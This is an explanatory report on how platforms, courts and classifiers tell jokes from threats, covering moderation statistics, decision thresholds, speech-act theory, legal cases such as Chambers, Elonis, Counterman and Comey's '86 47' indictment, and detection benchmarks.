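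Asking several people helps if their errors are independent. If three labellers are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all three misread a comment because they didn't see the thread, the majority will be wrong too, and collecting more labels the same way won't fix the mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that more context can also reduce agreement, because people interpret the same background differently. High agreement is therefore a poor guide to label quality.

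In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affect how reviewers label the samples. If such changes can raise the figure for nudity by about half, figures for threats could be at least as sensitive to labelling. Meta is also starting to use AI for this measurement. If that AI makes the same mistakes as the AI that removes posts, those mistakes won't show up in the published figures.

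Platforms could instead ask people about their purpose before they post, as Wang and colleagues suggest, which might make some of them reconsider. But a person making a real threat could answer that it was a joke.

### How certain should a platform be before it acts?

Once a classifier has scored Sam's comment, the platform needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that a post is a real threat, C_fp the cost of acting wrongly on a harmless post, and C_fn the cost of missing a threat. If the platform acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it leaves the post up, its expected cost is p × C_fn. Acting is better when:

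p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

If acting on a harmless post is as bad as missing a threat, the platform should act when the probability that a post is a threat is above 50%. If missing a threat is 50 times worse, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. About 49 out of 50 posts just above that threshold are harmless.

Most of the posts a platform acts on could then be harmless even though it follows the rule correctly. Say a classifier finds 1,000 posts with a 3% probability of being a threat, 200 with a 20% probability and 50 with an 80% probability. We would expect 110 of these 1,250 posts to be real threats, so if the platform removed them all, 91% of the removals would be mistakes. If each wrongful removal counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed threat as 50, removing them all would cause 1,140 units of harm. Removing only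 the 50 most suspicious posts would cause 3,510, because the platform would miss 70 threats.

The threshold also depends on the action the platform would take. In the next table, a missed threat always carries a penalty of 50, and the other penalties are invented to show the effect.

| Action | Cost if the post is harmless | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Send the post to a reviewer | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Remove the post | 1 | 2% |
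| Disable the account | 10 | 17% |
| Report the author to the police | 100 | 67% |

These thresholds assume that each action prevents all the harm, which is false. Deleting a death threat may spare the target some fear, but it leaves the author free to carry it out. Even if a missed threat is 50 times worse than a false alarm, if deletion prevents only a tenth of the harm, C_fn should be 5 instead of 50. The threshold for removal then rises from 2% to 17%, so fewer posts should be removed. A police report could prevent much more of the harm.

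The rule also requires a real probability, and a classifier's raw score may not be one. A model trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless posts might give Sam's comment 0.99. If only one post in 100,000 is a real threat, as in the earlier example, that score corresponds to a probability of about 0.1%. The platform should at most send the comment to a reviewer, but it would call the police if its engineers treated 0.99 as the probability. Engineers can correct the scores with a representative sample of posts, but the sample would have to be very large to include enough threats.

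The weight a platform gives to each kind of error is a value judgement. More data can improve the estimate of p, but it can't determine how many jokes a platform should delete to prevent one assault.

### Reviewers, appeals and the police

People have made most of Facebook's decisions about threats. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 682,851 posts and other items under its violence policy in the European Union in the first half of 2025. Software removed 11% of these automatically, compared with 99% for spam.

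| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically | Complaints about removals | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |

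The last column is approximate because some complaints and restorations relate to removals from earlier periods. The figures also predate Meta's wider use of language models, so the automatic share may be higher now.

Software still influences which posts people review. Meta uses it to rank posts by severity, how quickly they are spreading, and how likely they are to break a rule. Sam's comment would score high for severity and low for spread. Before launching a new tool, Meta runs it on current posts without letting it act, and reviewers check the decisions it would have made. This should reveal some of the weaknesses that old training data hides.

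If a reviewer removes the comment, Sam can appeal. About one in six complaints about removed threats led to restoration, compared with more than half of those about nudity. Perhaps the people who removed the threats made fewer mistakes than software would have. Or the person hearing the appeal may see the same sentence without context and apply the same literal rule. The first explanation has some support, because Facebook also reduced the distribution of 5,635 items related to violence, all automatically, and lifted the restriction after 60% of complaints. But this penalty is milder and doesn't require a violation, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

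Appeals are also a limited safeguard. Meta allows them "unless there are extreme safety concerns", so someone whose joke looked especially dangerous may be unable to appeal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people whose accounts were wrongly banned often have to appeal to more AI. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram don't give users an effective way to challenge moderation decisions.

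Reporting a user to the police is the most serious step. Meta says it works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act also requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. Meta's figures for its violence policy cover how common violations are, how much content it acts on, how much it finds before users report it, and how much users appeal and Meta restores, but not referrals to the police. We know more about the requests authorities send to platforms. In the first half of 2025, European authorities sent Facebook 77 orders for information about users in cases they classified as threats of violence, out of 1,937 orders in total. Meta cautions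 that such orders are a small part of the requests it receives from governments.

### What the official error rates leave out

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Very large platforms must report these separately for each official EU language. In its Facebook report for early 2025, Meta used an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together.

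The rates for individual languages on Facebook ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%, German at 18.5% and Italian at 23.1%. All 24 languages were above the overall rate of 4.1%, so 4.1% cannot be their average. The language rates cover only ordinary content on Facebook, while the overall rate covers both networks and apparently more kinds of action. Facebook alone automatically terminated 105 million accounts in the period. Most were presumably fakes whose creators never complained, so including them would lower the overall rate considerably. For someone who writes posts in Italian, the 23.1% rate is therefore more informative than the overall rate.

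Even the language figures aren't error rates. If 20% of automatic removals were wrong, but only a quarter of the affected users got their posts back, the overturn rate would be 5%. Meta acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". Meta also stopped counting reversals one month after the period ended. The indicator also excludes the 89% of Facebook's removals under the violence policy that people, rather than software, decided.

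An overturn rate doesn't include threats that stayed up. The closest figure in the report is for users who reported something, learned that Facebook would leave it up, and asked for another review. They did this 1.9 million times for ordinary content, and Facebook removed the content in about 10% of cases. That figure combines all policies and excludes threats that nobody reported.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that reporting templates under new EU rules call for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", along with the method used to calculate them. But a platform can't calculate recall from removed content alone, because recall also depends on the violations it missed. The requirement makes sense only if platforms also check a sample of the posts they left up.

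*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports under these rules, which eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025, with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions in the EU's public database. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave information in their reports that conflicted with their database records. X took a median of 31 days to submit a record, although the law requires platforms to do so "without undue delay".

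Removal figures are hard to compare even within one company. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok reported about 112 million removals for the second half, 93.8% of them made by software. It said that 97.6% of those automatic decisions were later confirmed. The later total included comments for the first time. The lower percentage might mean that TikTok's software got worse, that comments are harder to judge, or that TikTok measured something different. If the 97.6% is right, about 2.5 million automatic removals in the second half were not confirmed.

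Independent reviewers reverse far more decisions, but they see only disputed ones. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that the centre overturned decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its rulings up to August 2025. Some users won only because the platform didn't send the centre the content.

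All these figures, including Meta's figure of around 91% for Facebook, also count a removal as correct if the post broke the platform's policy. If Facebook removes Sam's comment and a second reviewer agrees that it threatens death, the removal counts as accurate, even though Sam was joking. A high score therefore doesn't show that a platform can recognise people who intend violence.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals?

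In January 2025 Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* describes a shift from searching for hateful content to relying on user reports. Meta also said that it would require much higher confidence from its systems before they removed a post. Raising this threshold amounts to treating wrongful removals as worse than before, or missed violations as less bad. Automatic enforcement would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations.

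Meta soon reported, in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began. But a platform can cut its mistakes by removing fewer posts. If it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, and later removes 250, 25 of them by mistake, its mistakes have fallen by 75%, but its precision is still 90%. Its correct removals have also fallen, from 900 to 225.

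*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report on transparency, cites research by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. We can't combine this with Meta's American figure, but a reduction of that size could account for a 75% fall in mistakes even if accuracy did not improve.

The best evidence in Meta's favour is its own report for the third quarter of 2025, which showed that violations were about as common as before in most areas. Nudity and violent or graphic content increased on both networks, as did bullying on Facebook, but Meta attributed this largely to changes in how its reviewers worked. If Meta removed far fewer posts and users saw no more violations, many of the earlier removals may have achieved little. However, posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so the reported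 figure can stay low even if people see more abuse.

*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Such a count depends on which comments the researchers collect and what they consider hateful. Meta denies that its changes led to more antisemitic content. Neither the count nor Meta's denial shows what happened to threats specifically, which remained among the more serious violations.

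There were fewer mistakes overall, but some were still conspicuous. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Meta restricted content or pages belonging to the Brazilian president's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

Meta is nevertheless replacing more human review with AI. Employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the new systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams had lost up to half their staff (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's results are averages. The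 systems could do better than human reviewers overall and still do worse on a comment like Sam's.

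## Why can the same words be a joke or a threat?

Whether a sentence is a joke or a threat depends on how its author is using it. Suppose four people post "I'm going to kill him" about a football manager after a bad defeat. One is threatening the manager, one is mocking a fan who talks like that, one is quoting a message the manager received, and one is just venting. Given only the sentence, neither a platform nor a person could tell the four apart.

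### What a speaker does with a sentence

The philosopher J. L. Austin described this difference in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), and Fisher and Howard apply it to content moderation in *Ambiguous Threats* (2024). An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in using words, such as promising, warning or thanking. A perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by using them. Fisher and Howard's example is "The window is open". Somebody might say it to inform a listener. A building manager who has just caught a tenant breaking the rules might say it as an order to close the window, and a visitor might say it to warn a parent whose small child is entering a fourth-floor flat. These are three different illocutionary acts, while getting someone to close the window would be a perlocutionary act.

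Threatening someone is an illocutionary act, done in saying the words, while frightening someone is a perlocutionary act, an effect of the words. A man can threaten a neighbour who laughs it off, and a joke can terrify a stranger who doesn't know the joker. The target's fear therefore shows that a post did harm, but it is weaker evidence that the author was making a threat.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an utterance a threat. The main candidates are the speaker's intention to threaten, the audience's interpretation of it as a threat, and words and a setting that fit the usual way of making one. When only their friends were reading, Sam's joke about killing Alex over the dishes was not a threat by any of these criteria. If a stranger sees the comment and takes it seriously, it is a threat judged by the audience's reaction, though Sam didn't intend one.

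Fisher and Howard conclude that platforms should judge a post by how a reasonable audience would interpret it, given the evidence about the language, the speaker and the wider context that author, audience and platform share. They accept that platforms can misjudge intentions this way, because a clumsy speaker may mean one thing and reasonably be taken to mean another.

### Why satire looks like its target

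Paul Grice, another philosopher of language, explained irony as a meaning the listener has to work out. If a remark is so obviously false or out of place that the speaker can't mean it literally, the listener looks for another meaning the speaker could intend, often the opposite. This works only if the listener knows enough about the speaker to notice that the remark is out of place.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1981 that ironic speakers echo a thought they attribute to somebody else while showing what they think of it. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig replied in 1984 that ironic speakers pretend to be a person who would say such a thing. In both accounts, the satirist borrows another person's way of speaking. For example, Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), which recommends that poor Irish families sell their children as food, has the calculations and reasonable tone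 of the economic pamphlets it mocks.

Satire about violence is hard for software to tell from a threat because it borrows the language of the people it mocks. For example, a comedian might mock a councillor who said that cyclists deserve whatever happens to them by posting, in the councillor's voice, "Any cyclist on the High Street after six tonight gets run over, and I'll be driving." The post includes a target, a method, a time and a place, which make a threat look credible. Readers will recognise the mockery if they remember the councillor's remark, but otherwise they will see somebody announcing an attack for this evening. Copying the councillor less closely would make the post safer to publish but worse as satire.

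Labeling a joke would help some readers. Poe's law is the internet rule of thumb that, without a smiley or another obvious sign, somebody will mistake a parody of extreme views for the real thing. It comes from a 2005 forum comment by Nathan Poe. But a label also spoils part of the joke's effect, and a serious person can add one too.

### When a post leaves its first audience

Friends usually understand a joke because they know the person who made it. Online, a post can reach an employer, a relative and the police at once, although the author would have spoken to each of them differently. Alice Marwick and danah boyd called this "context collapse" in a 2011 study of Twitter users. Screenshots and search results make the problem worse because they often omit the thread, the author's other posts and any profile note that the account is a parody.

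Paul Chambers, a 26-year-old Englishman, found out in January 2010 that a joke can be taken as a threat. He was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport, near Doncaster, to see a woman he had met on Twitter, but snow had closed the airport. He tweeted to about 600 followers that it had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!" None of his followers seems to have been alarmed.

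Five days later, an airport manager found the tweet while searching Twitter for mentions of the airport. The airport's security staff didn't consider it a credible threat, but they passed it to the police, who arrested Chambers at work. A police officer recorded that there was no evidence it was anything more than a foolish joke meant for close friends. Prosecutors charged him anyway, and in May 2010 a magistrates' court convicted him of sending a message "of a menacing character". He lost his job. A Crown Court judge upheld the conviction in November.

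Thousands of people protested the conviction by tweeting the same words with the tag #IAmSpartacus. None of them was threatening the airport. A filter trained to treat those words as a threat because of the conviction would have flagged all their tweets.

The High Court quashed the conviction in July 2012. The judges noted that although Chambers wrote "you", he hadn't sent the message to the airport or anyone responsible for security. It was also unusual for a terrorist to be so easy to identify, or to give hundreds of people more than a week's notice. The judges thought the message's language and punctuation didn't fit a serious warning either, though the lower courts had read the same text and convicted him.

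### Humour as cover

People who mean harm can exploit the same uncertainty. In 2017 HuffPost reported on a leaked style guide for the Daily Stormer, an American neo-Nazi website. The guide's author instructed contributors to write so that outsiders couldn't tell whether they were joking, and added that the joking was a ploy.

Anthony Elonis, a Pennsylvania man whose wife had left him, posted violent rap lyrics about her on Facebook in 2010, with disclaimers that they were fictional. One post adapted a sketch the couple had watched together, in which a comedian explains that it is illegal to say you want to kill the president. Elonis kept the sketch's form but replaced the president with his wife, described where somebody could fire on her house, and included a diagram of the house. She testified that she was extremely afraid for her life, and a state court gave her a protection order.

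Much of the post was a comedian's script. It frightened its target because her estranged husband had posted it and the house in it was real. A classifier that associates comedy scripts, "lol" and laughing emoji with harmless posts would score it lower than a plain threat, and anyone could lower a threat's score by adding them. Authors can also post something violent without deciding whether it is a joke, then call it one only if the target complains.

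A platform that exempts every post written as a joke lets people like Elonis threaten others, but one that ignores whether a post is written as a joke would have treated Chambers's post as a threat, as the court that convicted him did.

### What a text-only classifier can't do

These cases imply a limit on any classifier that receives only the text, however large or well trained. Suppose 1,000 people post exactly the same sentence about a named person, and 10 of them mean it. The classifier gets the same input 1,000 times, so it has to give every post the same score. The best score it can give is 1%, the share of posts that are real threats.

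The most accurate rule is to call all 1,000 posts jokes. It makes 10 mistakes, so it is right 99% of the time, but it catches no threats. Calling them all threats would catch all 10 and be wrong 990 times. Flagging posts at random doesn't help either. If the classifier flagged a tenth of them, it would on average catch one threat and flag 99 jokes, so 1% of the flags would still be right. In general, if p is the share of people using a sentence who mean it, then:

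lowest possible error rate from the text alone = the smaller of p and 1 − p

Better training can help an engineer estimate p, but it can't separate posts that look identical. A human reviewer who sees only the sentence can't separate them either.

Now suppose that 8 of the 10 serious authors send the sentence directly to the person it names, but only 40 of the 990 jokers do. Serious authors are then about 20 times as likely as jokers to send it directly (80% compared with about 4%). Of the 48 people who do so, 8 are serious, so the probability of a real threat rises from 1% to about 17%.

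| What the platform knows | Posts | Real threats | Chance that a post is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| The author sent it to the person named | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| The author didn't send it to that person | 952 | 2 | 0.2% |

Labeling every post a joke is still the most accurate rule, because even in the smaller group only one post in six is a real threat. Accuracy stays at 99%, although the platform knows far more than before. The extra information helps if a missed threat again counts as 50 times worse than a wrongful removal. Leaving all 1,000 posts up then causes 500 units of harm, and removing them all causes 990. Removing only the 48 posts in the smaller group causes 140, with 40 from wrongful removals and 100 from two missed threats.

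Accuracy can also improve if the platform checks whether the person named had already blocked the author. Suppose that person had blocked 6 of the 8 serious authors who had contacted them, but only 2 of the 40 jokers. Then 6 of the 8 posts from blocked accounts, or 75%, are real threats. If the platform flags only those 8 posts, it catches 6 of the 10 threats and wrongly flags 2 jokes, so it makes 6 mistakes in 1,000 posts instead of 10.

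More context removes the part of the error limit that comes from missing facts. The audience, the thread, past messages and earlier threats can each divide a group of identical-looking posts into smaller groups with different risks. If the platform knows those risks, the extra information can't raise the lowest possible error rate. The review of 168 papers on abuse detection found that few published detectors use much of this information.

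The rest of the limit comes from authors who have different intentions but identical visible records. In the example, two serious authors never contacted the person, and neither did 950 jokers. If nothing else the two did online sets them apart, no platform can find them without flagging hundreds of others. There may not even be an intention to detect yet, because some authors haven't decided whether they are serious when they post, and one who is joking then might buy a gun a few days later.

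The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that everybody uses the same words. Real threats sometimes include details that jokes rarely do, such as a home address or the time somebody leaves work, and a text-only classifier can learn from those. The limit of such classifiers matters most for short, common phrases. But the example also understates the difficulty of using context, because engineers have to estimate the risks from data. A figure of 75% based on eight people could easily be far too high, and each extra fact about context makes the groups smaller.

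### What courts need to know

Courts that try threat cases look for much of the same missing information. In the United States, free-speech protection doesn't cover a "true threat". The Supreme Court first had to distinguish one from political exaggeration in *Watts v. United States* (1969). Robert Watts, who was 18, told a group at a 1966 rally in Washington that he wouldn't obey his draft notice. He said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson.

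A jury convicted Watts of threatening the president, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The Court considered the political setting, the statement's conditional wording, and the listeners' laughter. A transcript of the sentence would leave out the setting and the laughter. Meta's policy is stricter about conditional statements, which it counts as threats.

Elonis's case raised the question of what a speaker has to be thinking to be guilty of making a threat. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't enough under the federal statute, because it let the jury convict Elonis without considering what he thought. A lower appeals court still upheld his conviction the next year, because it found that the evidence showed he knew readers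 would take his posts as threats.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) set the constitutional minimum for convicting someone of making threats. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages. She never replied and blocked him repeatedly, but he kept making new accounts. Some messages were hostile, and one told her to die. A threat classifier would not flag others, such as a question about whether he had seen her in a white Jeep. Coming from a stranger she had blocked, that question suggested that he was following her. Context can make a harmless-sounding sentence a threat, just as it can make violent words a joke.

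The court ruled seven to two that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew of a substantial risk that others would see the messages as threatening violence and sent them anyway. The Colorado courts hadn't required this, so the justices set aside Counterman's conviction.

American courts therefore examine both what a statement conveys to others and what the speaker knew. In Chambers's case, the English High Court similarly required prosecutors to show that he intended the tweet to be menacing or recognised the risk that it would frighten people. The court said that someone who means to make a joke, even a bad one, is unlikely to meet that test. The newer offence of sending a threatening message, in the Online Safety Act 2023, also requires intention or recklessness.

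A platform doesn't have to apply these tests, because it can remove speech that the law protects. It also couldn't apply them to every post. Courts can question witnesses, examine phones and spend months on one message, and nobody has found a way to answer the same questions from its words alone.

### "Death to Khamenei"

Platforms can also lack knowledge of a language or political culture. In July 2022 a Facebook user in Iran posted a cartoon of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then the country's supreme leader, whose beard formed a fist gripping a blindfolded, chained woman. The Farsi caption included "death to the anti-women Islamic government and its filthy leader Khamenei". The post appeared in a public group that supported freedom for Iran. It was shortly before a national day promoting the hijab, and critics of the government were planning protests.

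Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta's moderators found no hate speech but removed it for violence and incitement. According to Fisher and Howard, Meta usually allowed "death to" statements because they tend to express a wish rather than a credible threat. It made an exception for targets at high risk of attack, including heads of state, election candidates, activists and journalists. The post's author appealed, but Meta's automated system gave the appeal a low priority, and Meta closed it without a review.

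The author then appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. While the board was considering the case, Meta looked at the post again. It still thought the post broke the rule, but restored it in August 2022 because its news value outweighed the risk to Khamenei. By then the author had served a 30-day ban on posting in groups.

In January 2023 the board agreed that the post should stay up, but for a different reason. Farsi speakers, including language experts, had explained that *marg bar*, literally "death to", is a common political slogan closer to "down with". The board concluded that the author was criticising Khamenei and hadn't threatened anyone, so the post had never broken the rule.

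The different reasons mattered for other users. Meta's newsworthiness exception applied only to this post, so Meta could still remove other posts that said "death to Khamenei". The board's interpretation, which Meta later accepted, protected the slogan when people used it in the protests.

Fisher and Howard trace the disagreement to a failure to separate illocution from perlocution. The board asked what the author was doing with the phrase (its illocution), while Meta weighed the harm that might follow (its perlocution). An ambiguous policy encouraged the confusion. Khamenei's position as head of state may have made an attack on him more likely or more serious, but it didn't turn criticism into a threat. If anything, heads of state are especially common targets of angry slogans not meant literally.

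Fisher and Howard consider whether platforms should target posts that are likely to have harmful effects, posts that are likely to be prohibited acts such as threats, or some systematic combination of the two. A rule based only on effects could silence accurate criticism because an unstable reader might act on it, and could leave a real threat up because the target is well guarded. A rule based only on the act would treat a vague threat to a distant celebrity the same as one to a neighbour. Fisher and Howard defend a combination that first considers what act the post performs, which they call the illocutionary question. Presumably a moderator would then ask whether a post threatens or incites before weighing how dangerous it is.

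The standard of reasonable interpretation also changes what counts as a mistake. Two posts with the same words and shared context should have the same reasonable interpretation, so a platform that treats them alike has applied its rule correctly, even if one author is secretly planning violence. The two serious authors in the earlier example who never contacted anyone therefore no longer count as classifier errors. This makes the rule easier to apply fairly, but those two authors are just as dangerous as before.

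Applying the standard also requires people who know the language. The board could consult Farsi speakers about a single post, but a moderator or a program has to recognise the slogan unaided. Context could change the answer again, since a crowd shouting "death to" someone outside that person's home may well be threatening them.

### Seashells on a beach

The prosecution of James Comey, a former FBI director, depends on the digits "86 47". On 15 May 2025, Comey and his wife Patrice found shells arranged to form those digits on a North Carolina beach. He first took them for an address, then for a political message (Parloff, 2026, *The FBI proved Comey’s innocence. The DOJ indicted anyway*). Donald Trump is the 47th president, and Patrice Comey, a former waitress, knew "86" as restaurant slang for running out of something or getting rid of it. She sent her husband a search result with that definition,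 and two minutes later he posted a photograph of the shells on Instagram with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk".

Some conservatives said Comey was calling for violence. He deleted the photograph early that evening and wrote that he hadn't realised "some folks associate those numbers with violence". The next morning Trump told Fox News that even a child knew the message meant assassination.

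At 10:33 a.m. on 16 May, the Secret Service instructed its agents to treat "8647" as a possible coded threat to kill the president. It withdrew the instruction at 11:12 that night. A senior official wrote that agents couldn't be expected to document every reference to the number, and that they should return to normal unless somebody added threatening language or incited violence alongside it. The instruction was effectively a word list with one entry, and it produced harmless matches almost at once because people had been printing the number on T-shirts for months.

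In April 2026 a grand jury indicted Comey on two federal charges of threatening the president. Both require proof that he acted "knowingly and willfully", a stricter test than the recklessness the constitution requires. The parties and investigators have since collected much evidence about the meaning of "86".

| Evidence | What it supports | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant slang and most common dictionaries | "Get rid of", "refuse service" or "out of stock" | A less common meaning could still exist |
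| A 2005 slang dictionary | "To kill", as a secondary meaning since the 1970s | One specialist source, 20 years old when Comey posted |
| A soldier quoted in *The New York Times* in 1991 | "Killed in action" | The newspaper had to explain the term to readers |
| Salvatore Gravano, a former mobster who admitted involvement in 19 murders | "To kill" among gangsters | Gravano didn't recall discussing the term with Comey |
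| John Gleeson, a former mafia prosecutor and federal judge | No mafia use of "86" in any sense | Gleeson volunteered as an expert for the defence |
| More than 200,000 products offered on Amazon with "8645", "8646" or "8647" | Opposition to a particular president | Sales can't show what Comey meant |

Investigators mainly looked into whether Comey had learned the violent meaning while prosecuting mafia cases. They searched FBI files and at least 36 transcripts from a 1993 mafia trial in which he was the lead prosecutor, and found no evidence that he had. Two former colleagues on that case provided none either. Gravano said there was "no way" Comey didn't know the term, but also that mobsters avoided using such words in front of law enforcement. If they did, that would explain why the term isn't in the records, but it would also make it less likely that Comey ever heard it.

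Around the time of these interviews, investigators also consulted AI tools, including ChatGPT and Google's AI, and asked one of them whether "86" had ever meant "to kill". The answer was that it had, but that this was far from the most common use, and that a popular story about the term's mafia origins was an urban legend. The answer was reasonable, but the question was poor, because one example from any period is enough for a yes. Prosecutors needed to know what readers would understand in 2025 and what Comey knew. A language model can list a word's meanings, but it has no special way to tell which one Comey had in mind.

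Parloff is openly hostile to the prosecution and calls it vindictive, but the documents he describes give it little support. Rivas (2026) notes in *Trump DOJ charges James Comey for a third time* that the Justice Department denies its cases against Comey are politically motivated.

#### The arguments on each side

The prosecution's procedural argument is stronger than its argument about what the words mean. *James B. Comey Jr.’s Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes the government as saying that an objective viewer could read the post as "Kill President Trump", and that only a jury can decide what the context means. Prosecutors point to earlier attempts to assassinate Trump, the reactions of people who took the post as a call for violence, and a novel by Comey in which, they say, "get rid of" means "kill". They also suggest that Comey had a financial reason to cause controversy,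 because the novel came out five days after the post.

Courts usually let a jury decide whether a statement is a true threat. In *United States v. Burger* (2026), a federal appeals court revived a threats case because the trial judge had dismissed it without hearing evidence about the role-playing in an online game. The defendant's case is stronger if players routinely pretend to be violent, but someone first has to establish that they do. Prosecutors can argue that the Comey case needs a trial for the same reason.

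Comey's lawyers respond that there is no specialised setting to investigate, because Comey addressed the general public. They also argue that nobody can work out what "86 47" means by looking up each number separately, just as a "golden boy" isn't made of gold. People had used the same formula against earlier presidents. In *James B. Comey Jr.’s Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026), his lawyers call "86 47" a "well-known political slogan" that was common at protests in the months before his post. They also cite a *New York Times* report that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, had said others who posted the message wouldn't face charges like Comey's.

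Blanche's position isn't necessarily inconsistent, since the same words can be a different act depending on the speaker and context. But it means the prosecution can't rest on the phrase alone, and investigators failed to establish the facts about Comey that might make his use of it different. The novel wasn't yet on sale, so it is weak evidence of how readers understood the post. At most, it could help show what Comey himself meant, and his lawyers say it doesn't even contain "86".

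The best argument from Comey's lawyers is that the post wouldn't be a threat even if "86" did mean "kill". A threat conveys that the speaker intends violence. Telling the public to kill somebody is instead incitement, which has its own strict legal test and which the indictment doesn't charge. The lawyers rely on a 2012 decision by the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina. It ruled that posts calling on others to kill an activist weren't true threats, because the writer hadn't expressed an intention to do it. Prosecutors cite a case from another appeals court about a man who ordered his "religious followers" to attack. That court reasoned that a call to others can be a threat if they seem to be under the speaker's control, but it is hard to see Comey's Instagram followers as under his control.

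Outside lawyers doubted the case against Comey from the start. Turley, a long-standing critic of Comey, expected the indictment to fail on free-speech grounds (*Shell Speech*, 2026), and legal experts quoted in Richer's *Comey appears in court in Trump threat case* (2026) saw significant obstacles for the prosecution.

Judge Louise Wood Flanagan had scheduled the trial for 21 October 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge allows Comey to delay ’86 47′ seashells trial* (2026). Two days after that date, Bower, Columbus and Roberts (2026) wrote in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* that two motions were still pending, and Roberts (2026) wrote in the companion article that the case "may well go to trial". No court appears to have ruled since September on whether the photograph could be a true threat.

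## How well do current systems tell jokes from threats?

Researchers have measured how well software recognises sarcasm, satirical news and violent language, but they have rarely tested it on satire and sincere threats together. A model that scores well on each separate task may still fail to tell the two apart. For example, it could recognise every article in the American satirical newspaper *The Onion* and every blunt death threat, but still misjudge a satirist who imitates a death threat.

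A direct test would need sincere threats and jokes with similar wording, along with their context and good evidence of what each author meant. This data is hard to collect because sincere threats are rare and the people who make them seldom admit they were serious.

### What the existing tests measure

The experiments in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) used only 915 threatening texts, 606 of them from a hate-speech dataset whose contributors wrote sentences to fool classifiers and presumably planned no violence. The harmless texts came from general hate-speech datasets and were not chosen for being jokes. The researchers held back a tenth of the data for testing, including about 90 threats, so each missed threat lowers recall by more than a percentage point. A model that does well on this test has learned the usual wording of threats, which Sam's joke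 about killing Alex over the dishes also uses.

*Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) provides far more material, with 30,000 comments from Reddit, Parler and a forum for incels, an extreme misogynistic community. It mentions only one earlier public dataset hand-labelled for violent threats, a set of YouTube comments. Models trained on either dataset did well on the other, whereas most bot detectors failed on unfamiliar data. Violent language probably varies less between platforms than bots do. But someone labelling a comment from an incel forum can't know whether the person who wrote it was serious.

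Sarcasm researchers have much more data, though its quality depends on who decided what was sarcastic. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* describes several shortcuts. Early researchers collected tweets with the hashtag #sarcasm, which is quick but unreliable. Others used Reddit comments whose authors had added "/s", the site's usual mark for sarcasm. Both methods favour jokes whose authors thought they needed a label. Another dataset contrasts headlines from *The Onion* with real ones from HuffPost, so a model can succeed by learning the two publications' styles.

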